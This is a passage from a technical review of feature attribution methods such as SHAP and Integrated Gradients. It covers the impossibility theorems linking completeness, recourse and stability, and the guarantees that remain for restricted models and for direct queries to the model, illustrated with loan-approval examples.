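The theorem limits only worst-case rates, while the experiments with SHAP and IG measure average rates over the networks and inputs tested. Both methods could have done very well on average without contradicting the theorem, so the results don't follow from it, although Bilodeau and colleagues describe them as what the theory prescribes. The results are therefore separate evidence that the problem isn't confined to contrived models, which makes the experiments more valuable.

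Model complexity can't fully account for the negative findings about explanations, because on the tabular data the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better than SHAP and IG on the same networks. Those three methods depend on the network's behaviour near the input, which is what both tasks test. Günther and colleagues attribute the negative findings to complexity rather than to bad algorithms. The image results fit their view better, because the local methods failed there too.

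However, the image tests were a poor match for how people use heatmaps. They evaluated single pixels, and changing one pixel seldom changes an image classifier's output much. People usually want to know about a region, such as the corner that contains a watermark. The researchers also computed SHAP for blocks of pixels but tested it on individual pixels, so they used each block's score for every pixel in it. Every method failed, so the tests provide little evidence about completeness in particular.

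The simple thresholds raise another doubt about the tabular results. A threshold on a score ignores which side of the baseline the feature is on, so it would lead to the wrong conclusion about the refused applicant's income. It could also miss a steep response to a feature close to its baseline value, because that feature's score will be small. The gradient avoids both problems, and a test that first divided each score by the feature's difference from its baseline value might have drawn more accurate conclusions from SHAP and IG.

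Bilodeau and colleagues can answer that the theorem covers every possible test. That is a good answer about guarantees, but it doesn't show that a better test would also have failed on these networks. The experiments show that plain readings of SHAP and IG scores were unreliable on a range of ordinary small networks, but not how much a more careful reader could have recovered.

### Whether the scores were ever meant for this

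Defenders of the axioms can reply that the theorem tests the scores on a task they were not designed for, since completeness only requires them to add up to the difference between two outputs. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) makes a related point, that SHAP explains a prediction relative to a background distribution and not a move from one input to another. It proposes choosing the second input first, then dividing the change in output among the features, using only the model's behaviour in the box that has the two inputs as opposite corners. For a refused applicant, the second input could be a version of the application that the lender would approve. The scores would then show how much each planned change contributes, but someone would first have to find such a version.

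Bilodeau and colleagues reply that the tasks for which users consult attributions require knowing how the model behaves near the input. The reply is fair as a criticism of how people use the scores, and the medical papers show that some people do use them for such tasks.

People also still use SHAP scores to answer the recourse question. In one test in *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), an evaluator receives a model's SHAP values and a proposed change to some features, and has to predict whether the output will rise by more than 5%, fall by more than 5% or stay about the same. The evaluator is told to consider how the SHAP contribution might change, but the scores for one input don't contain that information. The evaluator therefore has to guess from general knowledge, for instance that lenders usually prefer higher incomes, and a correct prediction may depend more on that knowledge than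 on the explanation.

For spurious features, the baseline comparison can be closer to what the user wants than the formal task is. Suppose an X-ray classifier adds 30 percentage points to the probability of disease whenever the brightness of a watermark is above 0.5, and the brightness on one image is 1. The output doesn't change when the brightness varies by up to δ = 0.1, so the correct answer in the formal task is that the model doesn't respond to the watermark. With a baseline of 0, a complete method gives the watermark a score of 30 points if it doesn't interact with other features, and a hospital would rightly care more about that score.

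Raising δ to 1 would make the formal task cover removing the watermark, but the theorem doesn't apply to changes that reach the baseline. The corollary is therefore most relevant to spurious features when small changes matter, for example if the classifier responds to slight differences in an image's overall brightness. Recourse fits the formal task better because people can often change their income or debt only a little at a time.

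### Later tests on language models

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran a similar comparison on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features, and computed SHAP and IG scores for the probes. To measure the features' real effects, they changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this shifted the model's tendency to output "wonderful" rather than "awful".

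For the probe that was a small neural network, the size of a feature's average score had a rank correlation of about 0.28 with the size of its measured effect across 116 features, for both SHAP and IG. The sign of the score had no significant relation to the direction of the effect. SHAP, IG and gradient times input agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them has found the real effects.

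The linear probe result helps explain the failure on direction. The probe's weights, which are its slopes, correlated with the direction of the effects at 0.41, while average SHAP scores correlated at −0.05. For a linear probe, a SHAP score is the weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its average. Over many sentences these distances roughly cancel out, so the average score is close to zero whatever the weight, and much of the information about direction is lost.

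Scores for individual sentences were a somewhat better guide to the direction of the effects than averaged scores, but still a poor one. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features that were active in a sentence, the correlation between the sentence's own SHAP scores and the direction of the effects was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores.

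They also edited sentences in ways that should have a known effect. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, the methods identified the features whose activity had changed with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the methods scored 0.52. The attribution scores would therefore be of little help to someone checking that an influence is absent, or to an auditor looking for spurious features.

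This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it may seem, because the scores explain the probes, while the effects were measured in GPT-2. If a probe relies on different features from the language model, the SHAP scores for it could be perfectly accurate and still fail to predict the effects. The choice between "wonderful" and "awful" was also an imperfect measure, since it moved in the expected direction for only 70% of additions and 77% of deletions.

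*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) responds to the theorem by changing how the scores are made. Its method ranks the components of a language model by how much they help to preserve a behaviour. At each training step, it picks a number k at random, mostly keeps the k highest-ranked components unchanged, and replaces the values of the others with those from a run on a different input. It then adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer more often. The method was tested on models with up to 8 billion parameters. On a benchmark for finding the components responsible for a behaviour, it averaged 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry on the leaderboard, and it beat IG by a statistically significant margin.

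Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to their method. One is that the method learns an order, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the order, so completeness doesn't constrain it. This reason isn't enough by itself, because anyone can turn IG scores into an order too. That order can't contain more information about the model than the scores did, so the theorem would still apply to every test based on it.

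Their other reason is much stronger. Bilodeau and colleagues called for methods that directly optimise the user's task, and this method lets the user define the task as a quantity to minimise during training. The resulting ranking is good evidence about which components are enough to preserve a behaviour, because that is what the training rewards. A loan applicant deciding whether to raise or lower a feature would need a different objective, and could get the answer more simply by running the model with the feature changed.

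## Stability under small input changes and under retraining

A refused loan applicant would expect much the same explanation as before if they reapplied with a slightly higher income, or if they resubmitted the same form after the lender had retrained its model on the same data.

Sarpong and Commey list stability under small input changes as a separate axiom, with a weaker and a stronger form. *Continuity*, the weaker form, requires that the scores never jump as the input changes. *Lipschitz stability* requires that the scores never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Plain gradients have neither property in practice, which is one of the main reasons SmoothGrad and similar methods average them.

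Researchers have proved that pointing to recourse, satisfying completeness, and ranking every feature each conflict with some form of stability.

### Pointing to recourse without jumps

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider a user who can change their features by a distance of at most δ. They call a method *recourse sensitive* if, whenever some input within that distance would get the user a better decision, the vector of scores points from the user's input towards one such input. This requirement is lenient, because the vector can have any length, it can point towards any of these inputs, and the scores can be anything for users who have no recourse.

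Suppose a model has one feature, x, and approves anyone whose x is at least 1 or at most −1. Each applicant can change x by at most 1.

- An applicant at 0.01 can reach 1 but not −1, so the score must be positive.
- An applicant at −0.01 can reach −1 but not 1, so the score must be negative.
- An applicant at 0 can reach both, so the score can have either sign but must not be zero.

A continuous score that is positive just to the right of 0 and negative just to the left must be zero at 0. The method therefore either is discontinuous at 0 or gives the applicant there no direction, although either direction would work.

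The conflict depends on how far people can move. If the limit is 0.9, nobody between −0.1 and 0.1 has any recourse, so the score can pass through zero there without depriving anyone of it. If the limit is 1.2, everyone between −0.2 and 0.2 can get recourse by moving either up or down, and a continuous score must be zero for at least one of these people. Fokkema and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only obstacle for a single feature. A continuous method exists if there is a way to give everyone a workable instruction so that the people told to go up and the people told to go down never come arbitrarily close to each other.

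The same problem arises with a more ordinary rule than approval at both extremes. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least 60 or a debt of at most 10, and applicants can move by at most 10. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20.1 can succeed only by raising income, while one with an income of 49.9 and a debt of 20 can succeed only by reducing debt. Any recourse-sensitive method must therefore give these two almost identical applicants attributions that point in different directions.

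The general theorem covers any measure of benefit that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. Under mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which no method is both continuous and recourse sensitive. The proof constructs a one-feature conflict like the one above along a line in input space. The theorem doesn't assume completeness or linearity, so it also applies to the plain gradient, which the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover.

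The conflict does not arise when the approved inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Pointing to the nearest approved input is then both continuous and recourse sensitive. The linear loan model meets this condition. If a unit of income and a unit of debt are equally hard to change, the nearest approved application for the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 has an income of 50 and a debt of 10.

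### Where the popular methods fail

Every method must lack at least one of the two properties on some model. Fokkema and colleagues use the function x² to show how SmoothGrad fails a user who wants to increase the output. SmoothGrad's score is 2x, which is zero at x = 0, even though moving in either direction from there would increase the output.

An example for Integrated Gradients (IG) uses the function e^(−x²), which peaks at 0, and a user who wants to lower the output. With a baseline of 0, the IG score is e^(−x²) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at 0. A user at x = 2 who can move by at most 1 and reads the negative sign as advice to reduce x would move towards the peak and raise the output. Reading the sign the other way misleads users at negative x instead. Dividing the score by the signed distance from the baseline gives the right direction on both sides, but the result still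 approaches zero at the peak, as the theorem requires.

They also tested these methods, along with LIME and SHAP, on an automatic check of profile pictures. The check accepts a picture if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background is large enough. Pictures at both extremes are again accepted, since either a darker or a lighter background can create the contrast. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods and one version of LIME indicated a change that would work. For another, every method produced a flat heatmap. The gradient methods gave each pixel zero, SHAP gave each a tiny negative score, and a second version of LIME gave each a large positive one. Brightening or darkening the whole picture equally leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these heatmaps would help the user.

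Counterfactual explanations that show the nearest input with the better decision always point to recourse when it exists. For some models, they must therefore change discontinuously as the input varies. For example, if the refused inputs fill a disc, the nearest approved input lies directly away from the centre, so the advice reverses when a person's input crosses the centre.

### What to give up

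Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity first, because the purpose of the explanation is recourse. The resulting jumps in the explanation matter even though the points where they occur often have zero probability, because everyone close to such a point gets advice that a small change in their circumstances could overturn.

Their more promising suggestion is to return a set of directions instead of one. In the one-feature example with a limit of 1.2, applicants between −0.2 and 0.2 would learn that both directions work, and the others would learn only the one that works for them. Neighbouring applicants then always have an option in common. The set still changes abruptly at 0.2, where one option stops working, so it satisfies only a weaker form of continuity. But losing one of two options is much less misleading than having the advice reversed.

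Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, accept the jumps and tell the user where they are. In their example, a decision tree for German credit data refuses an applicant who has no savings. The applicant learns that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would be enough, that any larger amount would also work as long as they don't open a checking account, and that a new job or more dependants could change the outcome. The lender has to work out these limits from the model, since the applicant can't infer them from the counterfactual alone.

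### Complete scores within a linear region

A ReLU network's slopes are constant within each linear region, so one might want the explanation to be constant there too. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) calls this property *weak dependence*. Under it, the scores within a region depend only on the region's slopes and constant term, not on the input's position in the region. The paper proves that for piecewise linear models no attribution can in general have both weak dependence and completeness.

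Completeness in its usual sense conflicts with keeping scores fixed throughout a region, because the sum of the scores is then fixed too, while the output changes within the region unless every slope is zero. The linear loan model has a single region, and raising income from 40 to 41 adds one point to the output, so the sum of the scores must also rise by one point.

Srinivas and Fleuret use a looser definition of completeness, under which scores are complete if someone who knows the input, the baseline and the scores at both can calculate the difference in output. The plain gradient meets this definition on the linear loan model, because multiplying each slope by the change in its feature and adding the results gives the difference. It fails when the baseline lies in a different linear region from the input. For example, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2) both have a slope of 0 at x = 0 and a slope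 of 1 at x = 3, but from x = 0 to x = 3 the first rises by 2 and the second by 1.

The general proof is a counting argument. With D features, a linear region is described by D slopes and one constant, and D scores can't encode D + 1 numbers. Strictly, the proof must also assume that the scores vary continuously with those numbers, because otherwise one score could encode two numbers by interleaving their digits. This gap matters little because no sensible attribution method does that.

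Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the effect on IG with a function that jumps in places. A continuous function that a ReLU network can compute gives the same scores:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2 × ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2 × ReLU(x₂ − 1)

The baseline is (0, 0), and all three inputs in the table lie in the same linear region.

| Input | Slopes | IG scores |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3, 1 | 2.5, 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |
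| (4, 4) | 3, 1 | 10, 6 |

The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all of these inputs, but IG ranks x₂ higher at (1.5, 1.5). Srinivas and Fleuret call such scores counterintuitive, and these scores would mislead someone deciding which feature to change slightly. However, they correctly divide the difference from the baseline, because returning x₂ from 1.5 to zero lowers the output by exactly 3.5.

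### Giving the biases their own scores

Srinivas and Fleuret's remedy is to add more numbers. A ReLU network's constants are its *biases*, the fixed amounts that its neurons add to their inputs. In a network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and it follows that gradient times input sums exactly to the output. A bias works like an extra input that always equals 1, so for a network with biases b₁, …, b_F,

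f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ × ∂f/∂bₖ

The *full gradient* consists of the input slopes and the bias terms bₖ × ∂f/∂bₖ. All of these are constant within a linear region, and together with the input they determine the output without a baseline.

For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the slope for x is 0, the outer constant gets 1 and the constant inside the ReLU gets 0. These sum to the correct output, 1, but x gets no credit for the rise in output that it caused. This suits an engineer who wants to know which parts of the network are active, but is less useful to an applicant, who can't change a bias. The bias terms also violate implementation invariance, because their total depends only on the function but its division among neurons depends on how the network is built.

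For image networks, Srinivas and Fleuret combine all these terms into one heatmap, which they call FullGrad. They acknowledge that the impossibility result then applies again, since the heatmap has only one number per pixel. FullGrad still did best when they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, changing the output of an ImageNet classifier least. It did poorly on a task that involved turning a handwritten 8 into a 3, because the task depended on the signs of the scores and FullGrad uses absolute values.

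### Rankings across retrained models

Analysts often rank features for a model as a whole, for example by their average absolute SHAP value over many inputs. Caraker and colleagues ask whether such a ranking can survive retraining. They define three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher importance in that model.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
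- It is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

"Complete" here has nothing to do with scores that sum to a difference in output.

The theorem assumes that training can produce one model in which a feature matters more than another and a second model in which it matters less. Suppose a lender records salary and bank deposits, which are nearly interchangeable as predictors. Training could produce one model that relies mainly on salary and another, equally accurate, that relies mainly on deposits. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say salary above deposits. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it isn't faithful to the second, where deposits matter more.

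Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and the central theorem assumes only that two such models exist. The logic is therefore certain, but the result nearly restates its premise, because a fixed ranking can't match two models that disagree. It would be more informative to know how often good models disagree, and by how much.

For boosted trees, they derive a size for the disagreement. Boosting builds trees one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) traces the concentration of SHAP scores on arbitrary features to this sequence. A feature that happens to come first absorbs most of the signal it shares with a correlated feature, which leaves little for the other to explain. If the correlation is ρ, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the importance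 of the first feature exceeds that of the other by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.9 this is about 5.3. The derivation assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to the number of splits that use it. It also assumes that a split captures all of the feature's signal, and that the other feature then competes only with the fraction of its variance that the first can't predict, which is 1 − ρ².

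Their own measurements at ρ = 0.9 gave ratios of splits between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, much smaller than the predicted 5.3. A tree with a single split divides a feature into two groups, which captures at most 2/π, or about 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature. Correcting for this lowers the prediction to about 2.1, close to the measured 2.0 for such trees. Lean verified only that the formula follows from the assumptions, so the check isn't evidence that 5.3 is realistic.

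### How often rankings change

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. They found that 52 datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

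The 68% is the share of datasets with at least one unstable pair, and that pair may hardly matter to the predictions. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a lower bound because 20 models can miss some instability. However, testing the many pairs in a large dataset makes it more likely that at least one crosses the threshold by chance.

Correlation between features alone doesn't make their importance ranking unstable. In data on 32,581 loans from LendingClub, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never changed because age mattered about three times as much. Caraker and colleagues rightly conclude that instability also requires the features to have similar importance. That conclusion contradicts their broader statement that the impossibility is inescapable for standard training methods whenever features are correlated.

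When features are similar in importance, the choice of model can change which feature ranks first for many people. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants had a top reason for refusal that depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

### Averaging and reporting ties

As a workaround, Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their importance scores, a method they call DASH. Features that are interchangeable in the data then have the same expected score, so the analyst should report them as tied. This keeps the ranking stable but gives up completeness, since tied features are left unordered. In practice, two averages are rarely exactly equal, so the analyst also needs a statistical test to decide which pairs to report as tied.

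On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which pairs of features changed order from 19% to 4%. Close pairs need more models. In a breast-cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nucleus size still changed order 30% of the time with 25 models and stopped only with 50.

Averaging a feature ranking over many models shows which features are useful for prediction in general, which is what a scientist looking for risk factors wants to know. A refusal notice has to explain one model's decision, and a notice based on the average might cite a feature that this model barely used. Caraker and colleagues recommend the averaged ranking even for such notices. For notices too, it seems better to follow their advice for debugging a deployed model, which is to report that model's own scores next to the average, with a warning about instability.

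### Limits on how far the scores can move

None of these theorems rules out useful bounds on how much the scores change. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove such bounds for methods that score features by removing them, including SHAP and leave-one-out. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. If absent features take their values from a baseline or from random data points, then for d features

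‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ 2√d × L × ‖x − y‖

The same limit L on how fast the model's output can change applies when some features are absent. Each score is an average of differences between two such outputs, so it can change by at most 2L times the distance between the inputs. Combining the d scores multiplies this bound by √d.

On the linear loan model, L is √5, so the bound allows the scores to change by up to 6.3 when income rises by 1, but the actual change is 1. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, 2√d is about 776. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are often far larger than the actual change. In their experiments, though, networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower L, had more stable Shapley values, as the bounds suggest.

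For gradient methods to be stable, the model must meet a stricter condition, a limit on how fast its slopes change. For the bank that lends the smaller of two amounts, IG with a baseline of zero attributes a loan of 1 entirely to income when (income, collateral) is (1, 1.01), and entirely to collateral when it is (1.01, 1). The Shapley value gives each feature ½ at both inputs. With several features, the continuity of IG requires a model whose slopes don't jump, although Fokkema and colleagues describe IG as always continuous.

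For retraining, Lin and colleagues prove that the scores of two models differ by at most 2√d times the largest difference between the models' outputs, where d is the number of features. For baseline and random-baseline SHAP, that maximum is taken over all inputs, including impossible ones, while for conditional SHAP it is taken only over realistic inputs. Conditional SHAP therefore has a tighter bound for retraining, but its bound for input changes is weaker because a small change in one feature's value can change the likely values of the others.

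This helps explain what happens with correlated features. For example, suppose two standardised, normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9. One model outputs the first feature, another outputs the second, and the input is (1, 1).

| | Model using feature 1 | Model using feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random-baseline scores | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Conditional scores | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 |

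The ranking reverses in both rows, as Caraker and colleagues prove it can. But the conditional scores barely change, and a user who looks at the scores instead of the ranking would see that the two features are nearly tied. Caraker and colleagues report no benefit from switching to conditional SHAP in their experiments, but they tested the software's "interventional" setting, which computes random-baseline scores.

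Requiring a single L for all inputs is demanding, because one steep region anywhere raises L. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) requires the model to satisfy the limit only for most pairs of nearby data points, and derives a similar probabilistic bound on SHAP. The bound on SHAP can hold with lower probability than the limit on the model, because SHAP also runs the model on inputs with features removed, where the model may be less smooth.

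Newer methods certify individual explanations. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds random noise to the image many times and guarantees, pixel by pixel, that the resulting heatmap stays the same under any change to the image up to a certain size. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that earlier certificates of this kind relied on heavy smoothing of the classifier and were often too conservative. Their guarantee holds only with a stated probability, which they can estimate from samples for any attribution method.

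A stable explanation can still be wrong. Lin and colleagues point out that a method giving every feature a score of zero is perfectly stable. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that limiting the model's rate of change does not prevent the misleading SHAP scores described earlier.

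## Guarantees that remain: restricted models, dropped axioms and direct queries

Returning several directions of recourse and averaging over retrained models both avoid the limits set by the stability theorems, but neither shows how one particular model responds to a small change in one input. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues rules out a reliable answer to that question only when the user sees nothing but the scores, the model could be any member of a rich class, and the method is complete and linear. Dropping one of these premises can restore a guarantee, but doing so involves a trade-off.

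### Querying the model

The most direct way to avoid the impossibility theorems is to let the user run the model. An applicant who wants to know whether an income of 45 would lead to approval only needs to run it once, with income changed to 45. Showing that a feature has no effect anywhere in a range is harder, because the output could change between the values the user tries. The user therefore needs some limit on how fast the output can change.

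Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature. The user draws n values at random between x and x + δ, runs the model on each, and concludes that the model responds to the feature if any output differs from f(x). A model that ignores the feature never triggers a false alarm. If the output differs from f(x) by ε at some value, it must still differ at every value less than ε/L away. These values form a window of width 2ε/L inside a range of width δ, so all n draws miss the window with probability

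(1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each draw lands in the window with probability 0.4. Five draws all miss it about 8% of the time, so they detect the change about 92% of the time.

The formula is too optimistic if the change is largest at the end of the range, because half of the window then lies outside the range. For example, if a model is flat up to x + 0.04 and rises after that, each draw succeeds with probability 0.2, and five draws detect the change only 67% of the time. Evenly spaced queries avoid this problem. If the user tries x + 0.008, x + 0.025 and x + 0.042, every value in the range is within 0.009 of one of them, so a change of 0.01 always shows up in at least one of the three outputs.

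The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. With ten features, a random draw has to land inside the window on all ten axes at once, which has a probability of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues say that detecting over 90% of such changes takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, but their formula gives 88% for that number and needs about 22,000 for 90%. If the output changes only when all ten features are near their upper limits, the probability per draw falls to 0.2¹⁰, and 20,000 random draws would find the change about 0.2% of the time. A grid with three values per feature would find it for certain, but it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 points.

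The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, however the queries are chosen. Two cubes of width 0.02 fit side by side along each axis, which makes 1,024 separate cubes for ten features, and a model's change could lie entirely within any one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues use this argument to prove a lower bound on the number of queries. In this example, the bound is about 920 queries for 90% detection without false alarms. It holds even if each query also returns the gradient.

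Testing ten features one at a time takes only 30 queries, but it misses effects that appear only when two features change together, such as the increase in default risk from a short credit history combined with heavy credit use. The results also depend on L, which is rarely known for a neural network. If L is actually 10, the formula's detection rate for five random draws drops from 92% to 18%.

Still, direct queries have the advantage over SHAP when the question is about one feature. In their experiments on tabular data, Bilodeau and colleagues sampled 500 groups of features and 100 background inputs for a SHAP explanation. A limit on L makes three well-placed evaluations conclusive, but it doesn't make complete and linear scores reliable. The main obstacle is access, since an applicant usually can't run the lender's model and has to rely on the lender or an auditor to do it.

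### Simpler models

Stronger restrictions on the model can make the scores useful without any queries. SHAP scores are informative, in the sense of Günther and colleagues, for decision trees of limited depth. A tree of depth at most K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs. Once a sample of inputs has produced all of them, the tree's SHAP scores can no longer vary much.

Suppose a lender's model is a decision tree with a single split. An applicant's output is 1, and SHAP gives income a score of 0.4 and debt a score of 0. Only the feature that the tree splits on can have a non-zero score, so the applicant knows that debt makes no difference. The applicant can also tell from the positive score that the output is lower on the other side of the split. But the split could lie above or below the applicant's income, so even with only one split, the applicant can't tell whether a higher or a lower income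 would reduce the output.

Other kinds of explanation follow a similar pattern, with one exception. A counterfactual example that is the nearest input with a different decision is informative even for arbitrary continuous models, because every closer input must get the same decision as the user. Günther and colleagues note that practical search programs don't guarantee that they have found the nearest one. Without that guarantee, the user learns the decision at one point and nothing about the inputs around it, unless they know that the model is simple. They stress that a restriction helps only if the person receiving the explanation knows about it. If a closed interface hides the fact that the model is a shallow tree, the user can reason about it no more easily than about a deep one.

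For Shapley scores, a more useful restriction is to generalized additive models (GAMs), whose output is a sum of functions of one feature each. These functions can have any shape. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that random-baseline SHAP recovers each function exactly, apart from a constant, however strongly the features depend on one another. Conditional SHAP is guaranteed to do so only if the features are independent. For example, the model y² is additive, but conditional SHAP gave half the credit to the unused feature x.

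Recovery means that a plot of a feature's scores for many people against the feature's values traces out the function. Bordt and von Luxburg trained a GAM on a dataset about travel, and the scores from the standard SHAP software lay almost exactly on the model's curve. A user could tell from such a plot whether a small change in the feature would raise or lower the model's output, provided the curve doesn't wiggle between the plotted points. One person's score is still not enough to tell this, even for an additive model. Models A and B are additive because each has a single feature, and they had opposite slopes at the same score of 1.

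When features interact, Bordt and von Luxburg prove that SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved. They propose *n-Shapley values*, which give separate scores to groups of up to n features. These recover any model whose interactions involve at most n features at a time, under the same conditions on the value function. The loan surcharges show what this adds. For the borrower with both a guarantee and collateral, the scores are

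- guarantee: −0.5
- collateral: −1
- the two together: +1

Adding these to the average surcharge of 1.5 gives the actual surcharge, 1. SHAP gives each feature half of the +1, which is why the guarantee's score was zero. When the interaction is shown separately, the borrower can also work out the effect of giving up the guarantee. Each feature has two equally common values, so switching a feature reverses the sign of every score that involves it. The guarantee's −0.5 becomes +0.5 and the joint +1 becomes −1, so the surcharge falls from 1 to 0.

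That calculation requires features with only two values, and the number of scores grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 45 pairs and 1,023 groups in all. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest predicting income relied on interactions among many features at once. In a simulation, they could detect a seven-way interaction but would have needed prohibitively many samples to estimate it precisely.

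The alternative is to use an additive model from the start. Across the four datasets compared, GAMs without interactions were fairly close in accuracy to more complicated classifiers, though on the harder datasets some model with interactions was usually slightly better. A lender that accepts this loss of accuracy can publish the curve for each feature, and an applicant can read the effect of a higher income directly from the income curve. SHAP is then unnecessary, so the recovery theorem is a better argument for additive models than for SHAP.

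### Choosing the neighbourhood first

A user who can't restrict the model can ask a narrower question about it instead. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods all fit a linear model to the original one. The methods differ in their neighbourhood, which is the set of inputs on which the linear model has to fit, and in how they measure the fit.

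| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Points extremely close to x | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random points around x | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The straight line from baseline to x | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The end of that line, close to x | Slopes |
| LIME, SHAP, leave-one-out | Copies of x with some features removed, weighted differently by each method | Outputs |

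They then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least d. For example, the best straight-line fit to 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for x between 0 and 2 has a worst error of 0.25, so d = 0.25. The gradient at x = 2 gives a flat line that fits perfectly near 2 but is off by 1 at x = 0.

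The theorem is close to the observation that a straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, and the explanation may fail in a neighbourhood that nobody cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues contrast this with their own result, in which complete and linear methods can fail in exactly the region the user asked about. Han and colleagues are still right that it makes no sense to look for the best explanation before deciding which changes it should predict.

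Their experiments show that the choice of test largely determines which method does best. For a neural network that predicts life expectancy, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest and scored the method higher the less the output changed. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and leave-one-out did best when those features were set to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead.

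Bordt and von Luxburg dispute that Shapley values are local approximations, because the scores depend on the coordinates of x but not on the model's behaviour around x. The disagreement is mostly about the word "local". SHAP fits a linear model to copies of x whose removed features take baseline values, and these copies can be far from x. A good fit to them doesn't show how the model responds to small changes in x.

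To choose among methods, Han and colleagues propose requiring that an explanation of a linear model return the model's weights. The gradient and SmoothGrad do this. Integrated Gradients returns each weight multiplied by its input, so they suggest skipping the multiplication and reporting the average slope along the line. This change gives up completeness and corrects the signs on linear models, but it isn't enough for richer models. The average slope between 0 and 1 is 1 for both A and B, so it can't distinguish them, and neither could the original score.

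SHAP and other methods that only switch features on and off can also miss the effect of small changes in a feature. For example, sin(πx) is zero at both a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, so these methods give x a score of zero, even though the function's slope at x = 1 is about −3.1.

Fitting the linear model to the changes that the user has in mind, and then checking it, does work. For the refused applicant, a lender could sample incomes and debts within the applicant's reach, fit a line to the model's outputs, and measure the error on further samples that it didn't use for fitting. Han and colleagues recommend this kind of check and know of no LIME software that includes it. If the error is small, the line predicts most changes in that neighbourhood well. The line summarises direct queries, so it needs the same access to the model, and it can be wrong about a rare combination that the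 samples missed.

### Dropping or replacing axioms

If completeness is part of the problem, one possible remedy is to drop it. With d features, SHAP averages a feature's contributions to groups of other features separately for each group size, from 0 to d − 1, and gives these d averages equal weight. The equal weights come from completeness, which game theorists call the efficiency axiom. Without it, the weights can be any non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and the resulting scores are called *semivalues*.

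For the surcharges, putting all the weight on the contribution each feature makes when added last gives the guarantee +0.5 and collateral 0. These scores no longer sum to −0.5, but they are better guidance for this borrower, because the guarantee raises the surcharge and the collateral makes no difference.

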